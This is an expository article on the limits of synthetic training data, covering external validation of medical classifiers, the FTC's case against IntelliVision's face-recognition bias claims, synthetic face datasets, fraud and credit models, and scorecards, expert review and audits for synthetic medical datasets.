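External validation avoids most of these problems because it tests directly how well a model works at other hospitals, which is what developers want to know. In the bone-scan study, for example, the generator learned from 9,170 patients at one centre, and the researchers used its synthetic scans to help a smaller centre that had only 181 real ones. They tested the resulting classifiers on 7,472 scans from four other sites, which used different scanners and tracers.

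Without synthetic scans, the small centre's classifier was almost useless at detecting signs of cancer that had spread to the bones:

| Test patients | AUROC of the classifier trained on 181 real scans | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Own centre (cross-validation) | 0.436 | 0.251–0.639 |
| External site C | 0.487 | 0.333–0.647 |
| External site D | 0.618 | 0.590–0.644 |
| External site E | 0.544 | 0.500–0.592 |
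| External site F | 0.626 | 0.590–0.662 |

*Generative artificial intelligence enables the generation of bone scintigraphy images* reports that synthetic scans improved performance across sites. This is evidence for external-source augmentation, because the generator had learned from about 50 times as many patients as the small centre had scans. Performance without the synthetic scans was also close to guessing, which left much room for improvement.

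The outside test was necessary because the centre's own scans gave too imprecise an estimate of the classifier's performance. The confidence interval for its AUROC ran from 0.25 to 0.64, a range that includes both a model worse than guessing and a modestly useful one, so the same data could hardly have shown whether augmentation helped. At site D, the interval is only 0.054 wide.

A model can keep its performance when it moves to another hospital. AuntMinnieEurope's *Making data speak the same language* describes a general-purpose model trained on 20,000 abdominal CT scans with their radiology reports and diagnostic codes. It performed as well at four outside sites, including one that used only Canon scanners, although the training data contained no Canon scans. The model was trained on real scans, so the result is not direct evidence about synthetic ones, but it does show that developers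 can test whether a model transfers.

Testing at one outside hospital is not enough to establish that a method works everywhere. For example, simple mixing with RoentGen-v2's images produced a gain in Alicante but not in Hanoi.

External validation also loses its value if developers use it to choose among generators. Suppose three generators are equally good, and a developer uses outside data to measure the AUROC each one leads to, with independent errors of about 0.02. The one with the highest measured AUROC will appear about 0.017 better than it is. Developers who compare generators this way therefore need two outside datasets, one for choosing a generator and another, from different patients, for reporting the result.

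## Outside medicine: face recognition and financial models

Face recognition has ongoing external validation. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, uses photographs of real people to test the programs that companies submit, and publishes the error rates. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, used those results in December 2024 when it accused the Californian company IntelliVision of deceptive advertising. IntelliVision had added computer-generated variants of real faces to its training set.

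### What IntelliVision claimed

IntelliVision's parent company sold a home security system and a smart-home touch panel that used IntelliVision's software. Residents register their faces and later scan them to gain access. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, the company promised "zero gender or racial bias through model training with millions of faces" on its website. It made such claims from late 2018 to early 2024, attributing the software's fairness to the size and variety of the training set. IntelliVision also told trade customers that its accuracy was among the highest on the market.

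The FTC alleged that the training images showed only about 100,000 different people, and that the company then used technology to create multiple variants of the same images and faces. The complaint does not explain how the technology worked or how many variants it made. The company could have simply rotated photographs and changed their brightness, or it could have used a neural network.

IntelliVision submitted its software to NIST in 2019, 2022 and 2023. Its error rates differed by region of birth and sex. In December 2023, it was not among the 100 best at recognising two photographs of the same person. The FTC's complaint gives no rates for individual groups. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, calls the differences between sexes and races substantial, but gives no figures either. The FTC also alleged that IntelliVision had no tests of its own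 to support its claim of zero bias.

### Why variants do not add people

A face recognition network turns each photograph into a list of numbers called an embedding. If two embeddings are similar enough to pass a threshold, the program treats the photographs as showing the same person. In a false match, the program matches photographs of two different people. In a miss, it fails to match two photographs of the same person. If the program controls a front door, a false match lets a stranger in and a miss leaves a resident outside.

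The network learns to ignore lighting, angle and expression by comparing several images of the same person. It learns which features distinguish one face from another by comparing images of different people, and variants of existing photographs add no new people. Suppose a developer turns photographs of 100,000 people into 2 million images, 20 for each person. N people form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the network can still compare only about 5 billion pairs of different people. Two million different people would form about 2 trillion pairs, 400 times as many.

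The shortage is greater within a small group. If 1,000 of the 100,000 people are West African women, they form 499,500 pairs of different women, whether each woman has one image or 20. With 20 images each, the nominal coverage would be 20,000 images, but the effective coverage would still depend on 1,000 faces.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives a reason to expect variants to reduce misses more than false matches. Misses depend strongly on the quality of the photograph, and become more common if a camera under-exposes dark skin or is not adjusted for a very tall person. Variants with different lighting and angles could prepare a network for such photographs. False matches happen even with excellent photographs, mainly because two people look alike. NIST explains that false-match rates can differ between groups when the training set contains too few people from one of them, and variants do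 not add people to the set.

NIST measures false matches by comparing portraits of two people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. This is a harder test than comparing random strangers, who often differ in all three. In earlier tests, NIST found that many programs produced significantly more false matches for West African, East African, East Asian and American Indian faces than for Eastern European ones, and more for women than for men.

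### What the order requires

IntelliVision settled the case without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court ruled on them. The FTC received no public comments on the settlement and voted 5-0 in January 2025 to approve the final order.

The order bars IntelliVision from misrepresenting the accuracy of its software, its performance for different genders, ethnicities and skin tones, or its ability to detect someone holding up a photograph. The company may claim accuracy or freedom from bias only if it has competent and reliable tests to support it. Its records of those tests must give the number of images and, separately, the number of different people in them. They must also list any techniques used to change the angle or lighting. The order normally lasts 20 years.

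Counting people separately from images prevents variants from inflating a test set, but the FTC did not require the same record for training data, where the alleged inflation took place. The order also does not list the size of the training set among the things IntelliVision must not misrepresent. A false size claim could still violate the order if it implied something untrue about accuracy, and the general ban on deceptive advertising still applies.

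The case also did not settle what "bias" means. Ferguson supported the complaint but did not accept that an unbiased program must have equal error rates for every race and sex. Other definitions might depend on the developers' intentions or how hard they tried to avoid disparities. In Ferguson's view, because IntelliVision had not specified what it meant by "zero bias", it had to support every reasonable reading, including equal error rates.

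### Synthetic faces that outperformed real ones

Besides making variants, researchers now generate faces of people who do not exist. One motive is legal and ethical, since many large face datasets consist of photographs copied from the internet without consent, and the owners of several such datasets have withdrawn them. Another is balance, because a generator can produce as many faces from each group as a developer requests.

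Yeung, Teramoto and colleagues (2024) had clear success with this approach at Sony in *VariFace*. They trained their generator on CASIA-WebFace, about half a million real photographs. The generator first creates a set of synthetic people balanced by race and gender, then makes varied pictures of each one. To keep people within a group from looking alike, it calculates a diversity score for each batch of faces as it generates them and steers the batch towards a higher score.

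A recognition network trained only on these synthetic faces identified real people more accurately than one trained on CASIA-WebFace itself:

| Test on real faces | Trained on CASIA-WebFace | Trained on VariFace |
|---|---|---|
| Average of five standard collections | 94.7% | 95.7% |
| Racial Faces in-the-Wild (RFW) | 89.9% | 93.7% |

RFW contains African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces, and the gain was about four times as large there as on the standard collections. VariFace needed more images than the real collection contains to achieve these gains. With the same number, its average on the standard collections was 94.05%, slightly below that of the real data.

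The generator relied on two pretrained models, so this is not purely bootstrapped augmentation, although the synthetic data replaced the source data. CLIP, which had learned from other images and their captions, supplied the labels for race and gender. A face recognition network corrected those labels and provided the embeddings for the diversity score. The improvement may come partly from what these two models had already learned.

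*Beyond Real Faces* (2025), a review, found that most synthetic datasets led to lower accuracy than real ones for every ethnic group in RFW, although VariFace and *Vec2Face+*, discussed below, both outperform CASIA-WebFace on the standard collections. Networks trained on synthetic faces typically did worst on African faces, whereas those trained on real faces did worst on Asian faces. VariFace was the only synthetic dataset to follow the pattern of the real data.

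Mixing real and synthetic faces has not reliably made recognition fairer either. In *The Impact of Balancing Real and Synthetic Data on Accuracy and Fairness*, Atzori, Cosseddu and colleagues (2024) added balanced synthetic faces to real training images. Faces from diffusion models improved accuracy, but fairness stayed the same or got worse in nearly all the combinations, even compared with unbalanced real datasets.

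### Even labels and similar faces

Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues (2026), in *SynthFaces*, measured how demographic balance can hide a lack of variety. They used the image generator Flux.2 to make 1,000 faces with a general prompt and another 1,000 with prompts that cycled through ages, races and genders. They made a third set of 1,000 with their own method, which learns the distribution of embeddings from about 50,000 real faces, draws new embeddings for a requested age, race and gender, and uses another model to turn each one into a picture.

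| Method | Imbalance of labels (0 is perfectly even) | Average distance to the most similar face |
|---|---|---|
| Flux.2, general prompt | 0.891 | 0.257 |
| Flux.2, balanced prompts | 0.101 | 0.201 |
| Karpukhin and colleagues' method | 0.037 | 0.751 |

Balanced prompts removed most of the imbalance, but the faces became more alike. A developer who counted labels would have seen only the improvement.

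Karpukhin and colleagues' own method had a milder form of the same fault. When they generated 28,000 people, they found too many near-duplicates among the combinations of age and race that were rare in the real data. They filtered out near-duplicates, along with images that had visible defects or did not match their labels, which left about 15,000 people. The filtered set was less evenly balanced by age than the unfiltered one, so near-duplicates and other faulty images had helped to keep the age counts equal.

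For face recognition, the researchers made a separate set of about 500,000 images of 10,000 synthetic people. They compared a network trained on it with networks trained on two other synthetic datasets, Vec2Face and HyperFace. They set each network's threshold so that it falsely matched 0.1% of pairs overall, then divided the highest miss rate of any group by the overall miss rate. A ratio of 1 means no group's miss rate is above the overall rate.

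| Result on real faces | SynthFaces | HyperFace | Vec2Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, five standard collections | 76.4% | 88.4% | 93.5% |
| Ratio for the worst-served racial group, same collections | 1.10 | 1.28 | 1.53 |
| Ratio for the worst-served group, Balanced Faces in the Wild | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.06 |

SynthFaces had the most even miss rates and by far the lowest accuracy. (Karpukhin and colleagues describe the fall in the ratio from 1.53 to 1.10 as a 40% reduction, but it is 28%.)

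An inaccurate network can achieve an even ratio more easily, because no group's miss rate can exceed 100%. If a test has equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs,

accuracy = 1 − (false-match rate + miss rate)/2.

The SynthFaces network had an average accuracy of 76.4% and a false-match rate of 0.1%, so it must have missed at least 47% of matching pairs. At that miss rate, its ratio cannot be above about 2.1. Vec2Face's minimum miss rate, calculated the same way, is only 13%, so its ratio could be almost 8. Karpukhin and colleagues report the ratios but not the miss rates, so the network with the smallest gap may have missed a larger share of matching pairs in every group than the others.

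The comparison has other weaknesses. It includes no network trained on real faces, and the SynthFaces network is a larger design than the one used for Vec2Face. Karpukhin and colleagues put the Vec2Face dataset at about 300,000 images, but *Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation* (2025) lists 15 million and reports the same accuracy on the same tests. If the larger figure is right, Vec2Face had 30 times as many images as SynthFaces. HyperFace is closer to SynthFaces in size and was still 12 percentage points more accurate.

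The ratio also counts only misses. According to NIST, having too few people from a group in the training data leads to false matches, which the experiment does not report by group. *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data* (2026) measured false matches by group on RFW, for networks trained to recognise small, blurry faces. Synthetic low-resolution faces made recognition more accurate but did not reduce the disparity between groups. In every test, the false-match rate was highest for African faces and lowest for Caucasian faces.

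### A population without twins

A synthetic population can also lack a whole category of people. A network trained on the 12 million synthetic faces described in *Vec2Face+* averaged 94.93% accuracy on the five standard test collections, just above the 94.79% for a network trained on the real faces in CASIA-WebFace. But on photographs of identical twins, it was right 50.15% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The network trained on CASIA-WebFace scored 54.17%, and one trained on WebFace4M, a larger real collection, scored 64.20%.

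The test had 6,000 pairs of photographs, so a score has a standard error of about 0.65 percentage points. The synthetic result is therefore indistinguishable from guessing, while both real datasets clearly did better. The researchers suspect this is because generators define a new person as someone whose embedding is unlike everybody else's. Real collections include siblings, parents and children, and sometimes twins, but nobody in the synthetic population has a close relative, even though many faces come from each group.

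The generator was trained on WebFace4M, which has about eight times as many images as CASIA-WebFace. Training on WebFace4M itself gave an average accuracy of 97.23% on the standard benchmarks, so the synthetic faces produced better results than CASIA-WebFace but worse results than WebFace4M.

### Fraud and loan defaults

Banks have millions of customers but few examples of the events they most want to predict. If one card payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a model that approves every payment is 99.9% accurate and detects no fraud. Developers therefore add synthetic frauds or loan defaults to the training data, often until frauds are as common as ordinary payments, or defaults as common as repaid loans.

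This changes the probabilities that a model predicts, which matters especially to lenders, because they use the probability of default to set interest rates. Suppose that 2% of borrowers default, and generated defaulters raise the share in the training set to 50%. To recover realistic odds, the lender has to calculate

real odds = model's odds × (0.02/0.98) ÷ (0.50/0.50).

If the model estimates that a borrower has an 80% chance of default, the odds are 4 to 1. The corrected odds are about 0.08 to 1, or a 7.5% chance. The correction assumes that generated defaulters resemble real ones, so any difference between them can affect the price of a loan.

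Confidentiality is another reason to generate synthetic financial data. Transactions reveal where people live, what they buy and whom they pay, and banks cannot freely share them with each other or with software companies. Kulynych and colleagues cite an example from a 2024 report by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, of using synthetic transactions to fit a fraud model that looks for specific, known patterns. They also cite the FCA when they warn that errors introduced by synthetic data could have financial and economic costs.

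Synthetic data shared in this way must give nearly the same results as the real data when analysed, without letting anyone work out whether a particular customer's record was in the real data. Kulynych and colleagues argue that synthetic data can reliably do both only for a narrow set of analyses chosen in advance. But if the bank already knows which model its partner wants to train, it could train the model itself and share that instead. For open-ended research, Kulynych and colleagues recommend secure systems in which approved analysts work with the real data.

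Rare frauds are the hardest to reproduce in synthetic data while protecting privacy. Differential privacy, the standard mathematical guarantee, limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any output. The limit is a factor of e^ε for one person and e^(kε) for k people, where a smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 0.1, a fraud against one customer can make a given synthetic dataset at most 11% more likely, and a fraud against five customers at most 65%. A generator with this guarantee can learn a scheme that has hundreds of victims, but its output can show almost nothing of a scheme that has just appeared and has few victims.

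### Known schemes and new ones

Even without privacy protection, a generator fitted to a bank's past frauds mostly repeats the schemes in those records. If the records show thieves using stolen cards, the generator can vary the amount, the shop and the time of day, but it has no example of a scheme in which a caller persuades the customer to make the payment with their own phone and password. When there are few frauds, the one most similar to a given fraud may belong to a different scheme, so interpolation methods such as SMOTE may create a record between the two that describes a payment no criminal would make.

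A test on past payments can miss this weakness. Suppose augmentation raises detection of known fraud schemes from 70% to 85% but lowers detection of new ones from 40% to 20%, because the model fits familiar patterns more closely. The frauds in a random sample of last year's payments all use known schemes, so the test shows a 15-percentage-point gain. If half of next year's frauds use new schemes, overall detection falls from 55% to 52.5%.

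Developers can make the test more realistic by training on earlier months and testing on later ones, so that some schemes in the test are new to the model. If investigators at another bank have seen a scheme, they can also write down its steps, and developers can use a rule-based simulator to generate examples before any local customer loses money to it. The simulator adds real information, but only about schemes that somebody has seen or imagined.

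Synthetic borrowers cannot fill one gap in credit records. A lender learns who repays only from the people it lent to, but its model has to judge everyone who applies. If the lender used to refuse most applicants with irregular incomes, the few it accepted probably had some other strength, such as large savings. A generator fitted to those few can produce thousands of borrowers with irregular incomes and make the training set look balanced. The generated borrowers will tend to share that strength, and a model trained on them may misjudge applicants who lack it. To learn about those applicants, the lender would have to get repayment records from another lender that accepted them, or approve some of them itself and see who repays.

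## Scorecards, expert review and dataset audits

A lender can look for borrowers missing from its records only after someone notices the gap. A hospital that trains a model on another institution's synthetic dataset has the same problem, and it usually cannot examine the patients on whom the data was based. *The Scorecard for Synthetic Medical Data Evaluation and Reporting* (Zamzmi, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) proposes that every synthetic medical dataset come with a standard report.

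The six researchers, who work at the FDA, point out that images can get good fidelity scores and still be medically absurd, such as mammograms with several nipples and chest X-rays with misplaced pacemakers. In a text example, a language model summarising a patient's record added leg swelling that the record did not mention. Developers often score generated text by the words it shares with a reference text, a method that does not detect such additions.

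### The seven criteria

The SMD (synthetic medical data) card is a proposed report that centres on seven criteria. Zamzmi and colleagues posted a first version in June 2024 and revised it that December. The later journal version, *Scorecard for synthetic medical data evaluation*, keeps all seven criteria.

| Criterion | Meaning | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Congruence | The synthetic data have the same distribution as the patient data | FID |
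| Coverage | They reproduce the variety of the patient data and add valid new variations | Recall, convex hull volume, Vendi score |
| Constraint | They obey anatomical, geometric and clinical rules | Share of samples that break a rule |
| Completeness | They include every detail the task needs | Share of required fields present |
| Compliance | They meet privacy, file-format and legal standards | k-anonymity |
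| Comprehension | Users can understand how the developers made them | Rating of the documentation's clarity |
| Consistency | Their quality holds across subgroups and over time | Gap between the best and worst subgroup |

(A dataset is k-anonymous if every record shares its identifying details with at least k − 1 others.)

Some of the coverage measures need no patient data for comparison. Convex hull volume is the volume of the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the samples, with each sample treated as a point in feature space. A few extreme samples can enlarge this shape even if most of it is empty. The Vendi score is roughly the number of distinct samples in a dataset, after allowing for similarity between them. The 1,980 copies of 20 women that got perfect precision, recall and FID could not have a Vendi score above 20, which would reveal the duplication. But a program could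 raise the score by adding random variation to each copy, so a high score does not prove that the samples show different patients. Zamzmi and colleagues therefore advise developers to maximise coverage measures only within a range that keeps the data valid.

Constraint adherence is the criterion closest to clinical plausibility. A program checks each sample against written rules, such as limits on a tumour's size and density, and reports how many samples break a rule. It can also measure how close the valid samples come to a limit. Like the clinical unit tests for hospital records, these checks find only faults that someone has written a rule for.

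Developers can combine the measures for a criterion into one score and set a threshold. In Zamzmi and colleagues' example, the coverage of the real reference data ranges from 80 to 85, so a synthetic dataset is "good" at 80 or more, "moderate" from 70 up to 80 and "low" below 70. A combined score can hide a serious fault. Scores of 95 for variance, 90 for entropy and 60 for recall average about 82, which counts as good although the generator misses 40% of the real patients. The researchers therefore recommend reporting the individual measures too.

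### A card for 5,000 mammograms

Suppose a hospital has one mammogram image from each of 300 women, all taken on the same machine. Radiologists grade breast density in four categories, and dense tissue can hide a tumour. Only 15 of the women have extremely dense breasts. The hospital trains a generator on the 300 images alone and uses it to make 5,000 more, 1,250 in each category. Its card might include these entries:

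| Entry | Invented result | Exposes false coverage? |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset size | 5,000 images, 1,250 per density category | No |
| Congruence | Low FID compared with the 300 real images | No |
| Coverage | Synthetic images in 96% of real neighbourhoods | No |
| Constraint | 10 images (0.2%) break an anatomical rule | No |
| Completeness | Every image has a view, density category and diagnosis | No |
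| Compliance | No close copies of a real image | No |
| Comprehension | Documentation rated 9 out of 10 | No |
| Consistency | Coverage of 93% to 97% in all four categories | No |
| Task performance | A classifier finds 85% of cancers in real test images | Only with a separate, reliable result for extremely dense breasts |
| Reference dataset | 300 women from one hospital, 15 with extremely dense breasts | Yes |

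Every result for the seven criteria could be correct even if the 1,250 images of extremely dense breasts are all variations on images of 15 women. Congruence, coverage and consistency compare the synthetic images with the same 300 real ones, so they cannot detect what those 300 lack. A threshold taken from the reference data has the same weakness, because it is easy to meet when the reference dataset is narrow.

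The useful entry is the description of the reference dataset at the end of the card, but the template has fields only for the dataset's total size and the general characteristics of its population. A developer could write "300 women, all density categories" and leave out the number 15. Adding a line for each subgroup, with the number of real patients next to the number of synthetic samples, would fix this.

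### Organising expert review

The card also has space for an expert review. Zamzmi and colleagues value such reviews for catching subtle faults that automatic measures miss, but consider them subjective, inconsistent and hard to scale. Careful design can make the reviews less subjective and more consistent.

Expert review needs a baseline, so organisers should mix real samples with the synthetic ones without revealing which are which. If radiologists reject 12% of synthetic mammograms and 10% of real ones, the generator's faults explain only about two percentage points of the 12%. The dermatologists' review of 488 images reported no such baseline. *Ethical Medical Image Synthesis* (Jin, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) raises an ethical concern about deception in a reader study of synthetic lung scans. Organisers can blind reviewers without deceiving them by telling them at the start that the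 set contains both kinds of image.

Reviewers should rate whether an image looks real separately from whether it shows the stated disease. Doctors found the cartoonish DALL-E 3 skin images easier to diagnose than the more photographic ones from DALL-E 2. Reviewers should also give their own diagnosis before they see the one the image was meant to show, since seeing the label "melanoma" first encourages them to find a melanoma.

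*An evidence informed framework for artificial intelligence in rare breast cancers* (Alshreef, 2026) also separates technical quality from biological fit, in a rubric scored from 1 to 5. Radiologists, pathologists or data scientists judge technical quality, including obvious artefacts. Pathologists and oncologists judge whether the image, tissue type, receptors, molecular markers and course of disease fit the stated subtype. An image that looks convincing but contradicts the biology of that subtype should not support any claim about clinical performance. Other scores cover bias, privacy and whether the synthetic samples improve results on real patients. The rubric does not specify a number of samples or include a measure of agreement between reviewers.

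A review can miss faults if it covers too few samples. If 2% of the images of extremely dense breasts are implausible, a radiologist who reviews 50 random images from that category has a 36% chance of seeing no faulty one (0.98^50). To reduce that chance to 5%, the radiologist would have to review 149. If the 50 images came from the whole dataset instead, only about 12 would show extremely dense breasts, and the chance of missing a fault confined to that category would rise to 78% (0.995^50). Organisers should therefore draw a separate sample from each subgroup.

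At least two people should rate each image independently. Simple percentages of agreement are misleading when most images are acceptable, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Suppose two radiologists each accept 95% of the images and agree on 92%. They would agree on 90.5% by chance (0.95² + 0.05²), so kappa is only 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Each rejected 5% of the images, but they agreed on rejecting only 1%. They need a clearer definition of a fault before anyone relies on their ratings.

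A well-run review can still miss false coverage. Each of the 1,250 images may be a plausible mammogram, and a radiologist who sees them one at a time may not notice that they resemble the same 15 women. It could help to show reviewers 20 images side by side and ask how many different patients they see, although they would still miss subtler repetition.

### Counting patients and tracing samples

An audit of the dataset can find directly what the review may miss. The auditor counts real patients and synthetic samples separately in each subgroup. It is important to count patients, not images, because a mammography examination normally produces several images of one woman. In the mammogram example, the audit gives:

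| Breast density | Real women | Synthetic images | Images per woman | Chance of having no example of a sign found in 5% of such women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly fatty | 45 | 1,250 | 28 | 10% |
| Some dense tissue | 120 | 1,250 | 10 | 0.2% |
| Mostly dense | 120 | 1,250 | 10 | 0.2% |
| Extremely dense | 15 | 1,250 | 83 | 46% |

A count that combined real and synthetic images would show four groups of almost equal size. *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets*, a 2026 review, defines coverage bias as uneven coverage of subgroups. By that definition, an auditor would find severe coverage bias in this dataset by counting women, but almost none by counting images.

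*Synthetic data, synthetic trust* (Koul, Duran and Hernandez-Boussard, 2025), a viewpoint in *The Lancet Digital Health*, gives a similar example of 1,000 synthetic records made from ten Native American patients. It argues that such inflation leads to "synthetic trust", an unwarranted confidence that generated data preserve the diversity of real patients. It recommends, among other measures, reporting the ratio of synthetic to real samples. The two counts are more informative than the ratio, because 1,000 records made from ten people and 100,000 made from 1,000 have the same ratio but very different effective coverage.

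The auditor should also be able to trace each synthetic sample to the generator and version that produced it. Samples made by interpolation or pasting come from identifiable real records, which the dataset can list. When a neural network blends many records, as it usually does, the provenance label has to point to the network's whole training set. With these links, a developer can withdraw every sample from a faulty generator, keep test patients out of the training data, and avoid retraining a language model on notes it generated.

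Jin and colleagues describe how to label synthetic images. They recommend putting the word "synthetic" in file names, folder names and metadata, and keeping it visible whenever somebody views the image. Hospitals store scans in a standard format called DICOM, which has a field for the status of an image's content. The researchers suggest adding "SYNTHETIC" as a permitted value for that field. The metadata should also identify the algorithm, its inputs, its training data and the main evaluation results. Several labels are safer than one because a label in a file name disappears if someone renames the file.

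### Testing for hidden shortcuts

A model can learn misleading cues even from a dataset with plenty of real patients. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) describes a collection of skin images from two clinics, one for patients at high risk of cancer and one for general dermatology. The clinics used different cameras, and one clinic often placed a ruler beside the lesion. A classifier could score well by recognising the camera or the ruler, then fail on a smartphone photograph.

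Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA developed G-AUDIT, a tool to find such shortcuts before anyone trains a classifier. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025), since published in *npj Digital Medicine*, describes how it works. For each recorded attribute, such as the patient's sex or the image's original height, the tool calculates two numbers.

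The first is utility, the amount of information the attribute A gives about the diagnosis Y:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Suppose two clinics supply equal numbers of images, with 50% of lesions malignant at one and 10% at the other. Overall, 30% are malignant and H(Y) is 0.88 bits. Once the clinic is known, the average uncertainty falls to 0.73 bits, so the clinic's utility is about 0.15. (The tool also adjusts for agreement by chance.)

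The second number is detectability, or how well a network can predict the attribute from the image. The tool trains the network on part of the dataset and tests it on the rest, in rotation, until it has a prediction for every image. If the disease determines how the image looks, the tool trains a separate network for each diagnosis, because a single network could infer the attribute from the disease. An attribute is a likely shortcut if both numbers are high.

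Drenkow and colleagues applied the tool to ISIC 2019, a public collection with 25,331 training images of skin lesions:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

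The three leading attributes describe the photograph rather than the patient. The researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions, but a network could still recover each image's original height, probably because it recognised the camera or clinic. To estimate the possible harm, they added an artificial mark of similar utility to the images and trained a classifier. When they reversed the link between mark and diagnosis in the test images, AUROC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, since a real shortcut seldom reverses completely.

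The tool cannot show whether a link is legitimate. In records of 34,386 intensive-care patients, it showed that models could easily detect ventilator use and missing temperature readings. Ventilator use may reflect how ill a patient is, while a missing temperature may reflect how one ward keeps its records. Someone with medical knowledge has to tell the two apart. One attribute can also act as a proxy for another. In doctors' notes, clinical specialty gave more information than race or sex about two of three kinds of stigmatising language, but about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

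Drenkow and colleagues tested only real datasets. Their method could be even more useful for augmented ones, with "real or synthetic" as an extra attribute. Suppose a developer has 1,000 real images of benign lesions and 100 of melanomas, and adds 900 synthetic melanomas to balance them. Every synthetic image then shows a melanoma, while ten in eleven real images are benign. Knowing whether an image is synthetic removes 0.76 of the 1 bit of uncertainty about the diagnosis, far more than any attribute in the skin study. A classifier could learn to associate traces of the generator with melanoma. It would then tend to classify real patients' melanomas as benign, because their images lack those traces.

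This risk arises whenever developers augment only the rare class. In the cough experiment, for instance, every synthetic cough was an infected one. Ktena and colleagues avoided the problem by requesting synthetic images with the same mix of diagnoses as the real data. Training on real samples last may also weaken the shortcut, which could be one reason pretraining on synthetic X-rays worked better than mixing them with real ones.

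A low score from G-AUDIT is not evidence of adequate coverage. Skin colour had a utility of zero in ISIC 2019, which means only that it did not help predict malignancy there. A small group also has little effect on utility. If half of a dataset's images are malignant, a group that makes up 1% of all the images and has only malignant lesions contributes about 0.01 bits. The tool can therefore supplement the count of real patients but not replace it.

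Developers may find a shortcut and still be unable to remove it. Dartmouth Health reports that when its researchers tried to eliminate shortcuts from models trained on knee X-rays, they had only marginal success because the models learned other hidden patterns instead. Mount Sinai's *New AI Tool Addresses Accuracy and Fairness in Data* reports that a second auditing tool, AEquity, detects bias in training data and helps correct it.

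### What to record about a generator

An auditor who receives only the finished samples cannot reconstruct how someone made them. The documentation should therefore record:

- **Source data:** the number of real patients in each subgroup, the hospitals, dates and equipment, and who supplied the labels. For Watson's invented cases, this entry would have read "one or two doctors" for each cancer.
- **Generator:** the method, version and settings, and any pretrained model it builds on.
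- **Conditioning:** the attributes requested, and how often an independent check confirmed them.
- **Filters:** each rule or classifier that removed samples, with its threshold.
- **Rejected samples:** how many the filters removed from each subgroup. RoentGen-v2's overall rejection rate, for example, conceals how heavily the losses fell on the Asian group.
- **Known gaps:** conditions or groups with few or no real examples.
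- **Intended use:** the tasks the developers tested, and uses they advise against.

Most of this list draws on existing proposals. Koul and colleagues call for disclosure of the generation method, limits on random variation, gaps such as a missing stage of kidney disease, and the numbers of real and synthetic cases. They would require disclosure of the algorithm, parameters and source code. Jin and colleagues add that anyone who trains a model on synthetic images should declare what share of the data is synthetic and how the synthetic images were evaluated. Alshreef recommends an appendix that also gives the plausibility scores and states whether any improvement persisted on real patients. For the real source data, Koul and colleagues cite STANDING Together, a set of consensus recommendations on transparency and algorithmic bias in health datasets.

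Some of Koul and colleagues' other safeguards are less convincing. They suggest using SMOTE to preserve diversity in rare diseases, although it adds no information about patients outside the dataset. They also suggest that sensitivity in under-represented subgroups should drop by no more than 5%. With 100 sick patients in a subgroup, an estimated sensitivity of 80% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so a test of that size could not confirm that a model stays within the limit. Their viewpoint covers only tables of health records, excluding synthetic images and text because the risks differ.

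### How often developers supply it

There is no good estimate of how many synthetic datasets come with such documentation, but the evidence suggests that it is often incomplete. Jin and colleagues reviewed two published image generators in detail, including one from a team led by Sinha. Both teams clearly labelled their images as synthetic, but neither took reasonable precautions against someone downloading the code and mistaking the images for real ones. The papers discussed limitations of their techniques without systematically assessing how the generators fail. The skin-image generator relied on the assumption that a lesion's appearance does not depend on its size or place on the body, and Jin and colleagues would have liked the paper to declare this as a possible source of bias.

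Two papers are too few to establish a rate, but the review of 160 imaging studies also found widespread gaps in reporting. Nanevski, Mohebi and colleagues write in *Evaluating the quality of tabular synthetic data in health care* that researchers rarely evaluate usefulness, fidelity and privacy together. Competing standards may contribute to this. *Can I trust my fake data?* describes a complex set of rival metrics and terms and proposes a new framework.

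*Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* notes that health-care developers seldom audit finished models either, though guidelines frequently recommend it. The study audited two models that help doctors decide which patients to talk to about their wishes for future care. One tended to miss more of the Hispanic or Latino men whose race was recorded as "Other", a group whose results would hardly affect an overall score.

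### Cost, confidentiality and missing data

Expert review takes a lot of time. If two radiologists each reviewed 149 synthetic images in each of the four density categories, at one minute per image, they would need about 20 hours between them before looking at any real images. *A Multimodal AI Framework for Medical Education*, which tested a language model as an automatic image checker, limited its test set to 200 pairs of images and queries partly because a radiologist had to score each one. Automatic checkers need less expert time, but the AI models that judged synthetic skin images were more lenient than the dermatologists. Counting real patients by subgroup takes very little work in comparison if the developer still has the source records, so the effort involved is a poor reason for leaving it out.

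Companies may also regard their data and methods as trade secrets. *Possible Bias in Supervised Deep Learning Algorithms for CT Lung Nodule Detection* found that the training code and data of most commercial algorithms were not public, which made it hard to check them for bias. A company could let an independent auditor examine the generator in confidence and publish only the counts and results. A table showing the number of patients in each subgroup would reveal little about how the generator works.

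Publishing small counts can threaten patients' privacy, since an entry such as "one Native American woman aged 34 with lupus" may identify someone. If developers write "fewer than five" instead, they protect the woman, and users can still see that they shouldn't trust 1,000 synthetic records of patients like her.

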